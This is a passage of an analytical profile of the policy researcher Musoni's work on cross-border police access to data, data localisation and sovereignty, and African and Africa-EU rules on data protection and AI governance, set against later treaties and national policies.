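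Her description of the cloud gives further reasons to doubt localisation. Storing an encrypted file in South Africa does not make it readable. A rule about South Africans' data would not give police the files of a criminal who is abroad and uses a foreign account. A company with no office in the country may ignore a storage rule, just as it may ignore a South African preservation order. Localisation would help when a local suspect uses a provider that obeys the rule, but it would miss many of the cross-border cases in which police most need help.

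Requiring local copies would also remove the protection that Musoni sees in storing data abroad, because the journalist's foreign server is little use if the law requires a copy at home. Her support for local copies is hard to reconcile with her concern for people who need to keep evidence away from their own government. In the thesis she treats localisation as one way for a state to gain sovereignty over data, but in her later Oxford interview she distinguished localisation from sovereignty.

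### Policy and treaties since the thesis

South Africa published its final data and cloud policy in May 2024 without the general requirement for local copies of personal data. The policy requires domestic storage only for government data that bears on national security and sovereignty. Other personal data can still leave the country under the conditions in POPIA. The police therefore cannot count on finding a copy in South Africa and still need a way to get evidence from abroad.

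The main treaty on the subject is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001. It lets police in one member state obtain data from another without asking that state if the data is public or if a person with lawful authority over it consents. A second protocol, opened for signature in May 2022, also provides for orders for subscriber information sent directly to a provider in another member state, much as Musoni recommends, but with the states' agreement. South Africa signed the convention in 2001 but had not ratified it by April 2023, and only parties to the convention can join the protocol.

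The European Union adopted its own rules on electronic evidence in 2023, and they have applied since August 2026. They let authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce data, including content, but South African police cannot use them.

In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly adopted the treaty she wanted, the Convention against Cybercrime. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The convention provides for the rapid preservation of data and for mutual legal assistance in obtaining it. Unlike the Budapest Convention, it has no clause that lets police obtain data abroad with a person's consent. Its content is close to her own position.

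The convention also covers sharing electronic evidence about any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, whether or not the crime involves a computer. Human rights groups object that a government could set such a sentence for criticising it and then ask other states for its critics' messages. Those states may refuse if the conduct is not a crime under their own law, but this will not help a critic whose data is in a country with a similar law.

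## Policy work at ECDPM on African data and AI rules

At ECDPM, Musoni turned from police investigations to the rules that African governments make for data and AI. She was there by April 2023, when she was due to moderate a panel at the Transform Africa Summit in Victoria Falls, Zimbabwe. The D4D Hub, a joint AU-EU body for digital cooperation, organised the panel. In the Hub's announcement, *Building trusted connectivity between Africa and Europe*, she discussed the Global Gateway, the investment programme under which the EU had promised Africa an estimated €150 billion. She wanted European officials to consult African governments before deciding what to fund, for example by choosing fibre-optic routes together. She also suggested that Europe help countries without data protection laws to draft them. These subjects fit ECDPM's usual work, which covers the geopolitics of digital investment,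 digital regulation and African regional integration.

The D4D Hub and PrivCon Nigeria call Musoni a policy officer, while ECDPM's staff page lists her as a policy analyst. The staff page is at least partly out of date, since it describes the doctorate she completed in 2023 as recent. She very probably still worked at ECDPM when it published a paper she co-wrote on 25 November 2026, because the paper's web page links her name, but not those of her two co-authors, to ECDPM's list of experts. That page is the latest evidence of her post, but it does not give her job title.

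She also founded AIfrica Conversations, which PrivCon Nigeria describes as an initiative bringing together African voices to discuss AI's effects on society, the economy and politics, and how to regulate it effectively. According to her Oxford interview, she was an expert adviser to a project on AI in primary education in Africa. Neither source includes dates for these roles or any results.

### Data protection before AI laws

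Musoni set out her position on AI regulation in the second half of 2023, in ECDPM's *Looking into the crystal ball*. She argued that African countries should put passing and enforcing data protection laws, which already cover biometrics, profiling and automated processing of personal data, ahead of making AI laws. Her example was Worldcoin, a company that scanned Kenyans' eyeballs in exchange for digital tokens worth about $49. Kenya had no AI law, but the authorities suspended the company's operations while they investigated.

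Musoni wanted the countries that still had no data protection law to pass one, and every country to have an independent regulator that could impose serious fines. She warned that if fines were small, foreign companies would see little risk in testing products on Africans without following local law. Regulators could also pool their expertise to draft model rules for particular technologies, such as facial recognition. Meanwhile, governments could set up "regulatory sandboxes", where companies try out products under official supervision, and later use the lessons to write AI laws.

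Kenya's experience with Worldcoin largely supports her. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) summarises a later study by Grace Mutung'u and two colleagues, which found that the company had breached Kenya's Data Protection Act several times and that there were problems with enforcement, particularly over the deletion of data. The existing law therefore covered the company's conduct, and the weak point was enforcement, as Musoni had identified.

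Her argument is weaker for harms that do not depend on misusing personal data. A data protection regulator can do little about a false story that contains no private information, for example. A few months later, she listed AI-generated disinformation among the reasons governments would want to regulate, with elections due in nearly 20 African countries in 2024.

She also wanted governments to bargain with technology companies. Africa has the world's youngest population, so these companies want its data and its future customers, and governments can demand investment or training for local businesses in return. *Africa's Digital Edge* (Bômont and Marangio, 2026) gives some support to this idea, describing how China, the United States, South Korea and India compete to shape African digital markets while African governments look for more suppliers and more autonomy. But the plan is in tension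 with data protection, because the people whose data attracts the companies take no part in the negotiation.

Musoni counted on the Malabo Convention, the AU's 2014 treaty on cybersecurity, electronic commerce and personal data, to regulate some aspects of AI. It took nine years for 15 countries to ratify it, and Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria and South Africa were not among them. Much of the continent therefore depends on national laws, which have grown in number. *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a survey by CIPIT at Strathmore University in Kenya, counted 44 countries with data protection laws and 37 with working regulators in April 2026. These totals do not show how many of the regulators have the "teeth" Musoni asked for.

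### Sovereignty without compulsory local storage

Musoni explained her view of digital sovereignty in *Diversity in digital sovereignty approaches highlights the global impact*, an interview for GEG Oxford, a University of Oxford research programme. The interview is undated, but she counts 15 ratifications of the Malabo Convention and describes South Africa as still considering a localisation policy, which places it between mid-2023 and May 2024.

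She defines digital sovereignty as a state's control over digital infrastructure and data in its territory, wherever the data is hosted. The EU lags behind the United States and China in technology, so it pursues sovereignty by writing rules that reach beyond its borders, such as the GDPR, and encouraging other regions to copy them. The United States favours the free movement of data, which benefits its dominant companies, but keeps control over their data through the CLOUD Act. China controls data much more tightly. In her account, it makes companies move critical information to state-run servers and gives itself privileged access to data that originates in the country.

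Musoni says people in Africa often equate sovereignty with data localisation, assuming that governments will control data if the data centres are on the continent and belong to Africans. She counters this by citing two AU policies, the Digital Transformation Strategy of 2020 and the Data Policy Framework of 2022, which support sovereignty over data but warn against strict requirements for local storage.

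This shows what the AU's policy is but doesn't justify it. Her American example is a better argument. If the United States can order an American company to hand over data stored anywhere, it can obtain data from a server that the company runs in Lusaka. Her Chinese example supports the opposite view, because China does use local storage to strengthen its control. Localisation can therefore serve sovereignty if a state has its own technology companies and can enforce its rules, but few African states meet both conditions.

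African governments have very different rules on storing data and sending it abroad. Ghana lets data leave the country and does not require local storage, while Zambia has strict storage rules. Musoni expected countries to keep building data centres but to share more data with one another as they adopted the AU framework. She had been more supportive of compulsory local copies in her thesis, where the aim was to help the police.

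At least some people in the field have shared the confusion she describes. In APC's *Voices from AfriSIG 2026*, the digital policy advocate Yao Amevi Sossou recalls that he used to hear "sovereignty" and think of data localisation. In a course on internet governance in Accra, he learned to ask who sets the terms for collecting data and who profits from it.

### Hopes for a continental AI strategy

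By January 2024, the AU had drafted a continental AI strategy but had not published it. In *Envisioning Africa's AI governance landscape in 2024*, Musoni (2024) described what the strategy should contain and made other forecasts for the year. She wanted the AU to address the shortage of African data, which leaves Africans using imported systems that are biased against them. She also wanted the strategy to protect human rights, including from mass surveillance, and to draw on African values such as *ubuntu*, which puts the community before the individual. Finally, she wanted the AU to have a mechanism for helping its members carry out the strategy.

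Some of her forecasts were right. She expected the AU to endorse the strategy at its February summit, but its Executive Council did so in July, according to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). She counted fewer than ten African countries with AI strategies or policies and expected more. By June 2026 there were over a dozen, according to Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026).

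She wrongly expected South Africa to "lead the pack". The country withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 after AI-generated academic and legal references turned up in the published text.

Her hope for a mechanism to help member states has also gone largely unmet. Yilma and Wodajo attribute this to how the AU produced the strategy. The AU wanted a common African position for the UN talks in New York on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, more than it wanted rules for Africa. The idea for the strategy dated from 2019, but most of the work on the text took place between April and July 2024, during those talks. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the AU Commission, told ministers that the strategy and a companion document would serve as "advocacy instruments" in the negotiations.

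The text shows signs of haste. The AU recommends foreign laws as examples of best practice, including a Canadian act and a British regulation, but Yilma and Wodajo point out that Canada had not enacted its bill and Britain had not formally introduced a regulation. The AU proposes an AI ethics board and an advisory board, but it leaves member states with the "ultimate and critical" responsibility for carrying out the strategy and sets out no clear path to legislation.

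Sossou reached a similar conclusion in late 2026, after spending five days assessing the strategy with regulators, judges, campaigners and business people. He found strong commitments to human rights and inclusion, but few mechanisms to make them binding, funded or enforceable. His account is weaker evidence than Yilma and Wodajo's study of the documents, because it is one participant's report of a role-play exercise.

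Calling the AU strategy a failure on this basis would be unfair, because the EU also began with strategies, in 2018, and took years to turn them into its AI Act. Musoni had described the AU strategy as a blueprint for national ones, and it may yet work that way. Ghana and Zimbabwe launched AI strategies in 2026, although none of the bodies Zimbabwe planned was operating yet. Whitehead (2026) reports in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* that a draft strategy for the bloc was before its ministers in November 2026.

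The AU's data framework has had more practical support. In 2025 the campaign group CIPESA worked with the AU and a programme of the German agency GIZ to help countries and regional blocs write policies based on the framework, according to Nanfuka's *How CIPESA Is Supporting Harmonised Data Governance in African Countries* (2025). This is close to the mechanism Musoni wanted, but it depends on German backing.

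### Why governments depart from AU policy

Musoni and two ECDPM colleagues, Karkare and Teevan, investigated the gap between continental plans and national practice. Their paper, *Cross-border data flows in Africa* (2024), draws on over 60 interviews with officials, experts and companies, and on case studies of Senegal, Nigeria and Mozambique. Its evidence is much firmer than that in her shorter pieces.

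They found that the AU's policies mostly agree with one another and all favour letting data move between African countries under clear conditions. But the policies are either too weak or too vague to change what governments do. The Malabo Convention is binding but gives little guidance on transfers. The Data Policy Framework gives more guidance and covers both personal and non-personal data, but it is voluntary. A draft trade protocol would remove storage requirements, with an exception for "legitimate public policy objectives" that governments could interpret very broadly.

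Governments then follow their national interests. Nigeria once required local processing and storage to help its own technology firms. It now allows data transfers abroad on certain conditions, but its list of safe destinations includes the United States and Bahrain, which the paper describes as lacking robust national data protection laws. Senegal requires local storage and opened a national data centre in 2021 with Chinese finance and Huawei equipment. Mozambique's government has been pressing public bodies to use its national data centre, which was only about half full.

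Mozambique also shows how little the Malabo Convention does by itself. Botswana left Mozambique, which had ratified the treaty, off its list of safe destinations for data but included South Africa, which had not. Musoni and colleagues attribute this to trade ties. A simpler legal explanation is that South Africa had a data protection law and Mozambique did not.

They recommend that the AU create a common system for classifying data and a task force on data flows, and that governments learn from each other. They also want the EU to share its experience and help pay for infrastructure. The European Commission funded the paper, but they report objections to European involvement. Some interviewees doubted how far AU members had shaped the Data Policy Framework, which Germany helped to develop through GIZ.

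An interactive online tool accompanying the paper maps Africa's main continental and national digital policies and laws, especially those on personal data. In ECDPM's *Mapping AI governance in Africa*, Musoni presented the tool as a resource for anyone who wants to work with African governments on AI. She hoped to extend it beyond data sharing and announced a further project on AI in health, education and agriculture.

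### Common AI rules with Europe

Musoni's most ambitious proposal, made with Verengai Mabika after the AU-EU summit of November 2025, is that Africa and Europe jointly write a framework for governing AI. *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* calls the summit's declaration weak because it does not mention the AU's own frameworks on AI and data and ignores biased algorithms, job losses and the exploitation of people's data. Musoni and Mabika prefer a May 2025 statement in which ministers from both sides promised to align their AI rules on the basis of shared values, and they ask for a roadmap with milestones to carry it out.

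They see enough common ground to begin, since the EU has experience of regulation, the AU has a strategy centred on development, and both speak of AI that serves people and respects their rights. They also think the EU is less sure of its own model than it was. They cite its "digital omnibus" of November 2025, which they say postponed much of the AI Act, although it was then only a proposal from the European Commission.

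They identify mistrust over data as the main obstacle. They write that European companies in Africa put GDPR compliance ahead of local law and so bypass African regulators, but they name no company. The 2024 paper on data flows supports part of this complaint, describing companies that found it cheaper to apply the GDPR in Africa and then lobbied governments there for similar laws.

Musoni and Mabika want to replace the relationship between a "standards-setter" and a "standards-taker" with one in which both sides contribute. They would build the framework on three principles. The first is to prevent "digital colonialism" by supporting African models, infrastructure and datasets. The second is to strengthen the institutions that hold AI developers to account, such as data protection authorities. The third is to require risk assessments, including an assessment of the effect on fundamental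 rights before anyone uses a high-risk system such as biometric identification. They recommend the EU's AI Act as a model for these assessments.

In ECDPM's podcast *AI in Africa*, Musoni illustrates the first problem with the experience of Masakhane, a group that builds language technology for African languages. When it looked for text to train its models, the most comprehensive collection it found was a Bible in hundreds of local languages, but the Jehovah's Witnesses, a US-based organisation, held the copyright. Masakhane began collecting its own data instead.

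Musoni and Mabika's practical proposals treat Africa and Europe less equally than their principles do. They suggest sandboxes in which African companies could test AI systems and show that the systems comply with EU rules. This would help those companies sell in Europe, but Africa would be meeting standards set by Europe. Musoni and Mabika do not propose that European companies prove compliance with African rules, or name an EU rule that should change. They also do not explain whether the framework would be binding or who would enforce it, an omission similar to the one they criticise in the summit declaration.

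Ubuntu is meant to supply some of the African content, and South Africa and the AU had recently secured its inclusion in a G20 declaration. But the writer Nanjala Nyabola, whose work Yilma and Wodajo summarise, criticises superficial uses of it and calls for deeper engagement with African philosophy. Musoni and Mabika do not identify a rule that would be different because of ubuntu.

Yilma and Mutung'u have more basic doubts about European rules, and argue in their allAfrica article that copying the European model will not work. Ethiopia's draft AI law shows one reason for concern: a country can copy the text of a European law much more easily than it can create an independent regulator. The draft follows the EU's method of sorting AI systems by risk and banning some of them, but it gives regulatory powers to the Ethiopian AI Institute, which also develops and markets AI products.

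In *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation, criticises the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to other countries. It calls this "regulatory imperialism" and argues that laws like the GDPR raise costs and make it harder for local firms to compete with Western ones. Industry often makes this argument, but there is also some independent evidence on trade. *The Brussels effect in Africa* estimates the impact of different data rules using a standard statistical model of trade and data on 54 countries. The EU model does not appear to increase trade in digital services between African countries. This weakens the economic argument for copying the EU model, but does not affect the argument for protecting people's privacy.

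Musoni's position withstands much of this criticism because she does not recommend copying European rules. In 2023 she warned Europe against imposing its approach, and with Mabika she writes that Africa should set its own agenda and adapt European rules selectively. But African governments will find it harder to reject European ideas if European money pays for the drafting. In May 2026 the Kenyan organisation Lawyers Hub launched a report in Nairobi on the same kind of cooperation. It too had a European partner, the French development agency (TechTrendsKE, *Lawyers Hub Report Tracks Africa's Growing Influence in AI Policy*, 2026).

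### The 2026 survey of African AI and data rules

Musoni returned to foreign influence in *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa* (Okolo, Abiero and Musoni), which ECDPM published on 25 November 2026. The paper maps data protection laws, data strategies and AI policies in every region of the continent. It then examines the outside forces that shape them, including the reach of the GDPR and the AI Act beyond Europe, rivalry between the United States and China, and international summits on AI safety. Chinasa T. Okolo had already written about that rivalry in *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (2026), which describes how the two powers compete for influence through different kinds of support for African AI, while development agencies invest heavily in research and digital governance.

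Okolo and colleagues find that progress is uneven and that governments still pay too little attention to how much AI and data governance depend on each other. They recommend working on data infrastructure, institutions, regional coordination and ethical accountability at the same time.

This differs in emphasis from Musoni's advice in 2023, when she wanted data protection first and AI laws later. The change is understandable, since most African countries now have data protection laws, and Kenya and Ethiopia have drafted AI laws without waiting for the rest of her programme. But doing everything at once carries a risk that she and her colleagues described in 2024, borrowing the term "premature load bearing" for what happens when a state attempts too much too soon with too few trained staff and too little money. A government with one small data protection office may still do better to follow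 her earlier advice.
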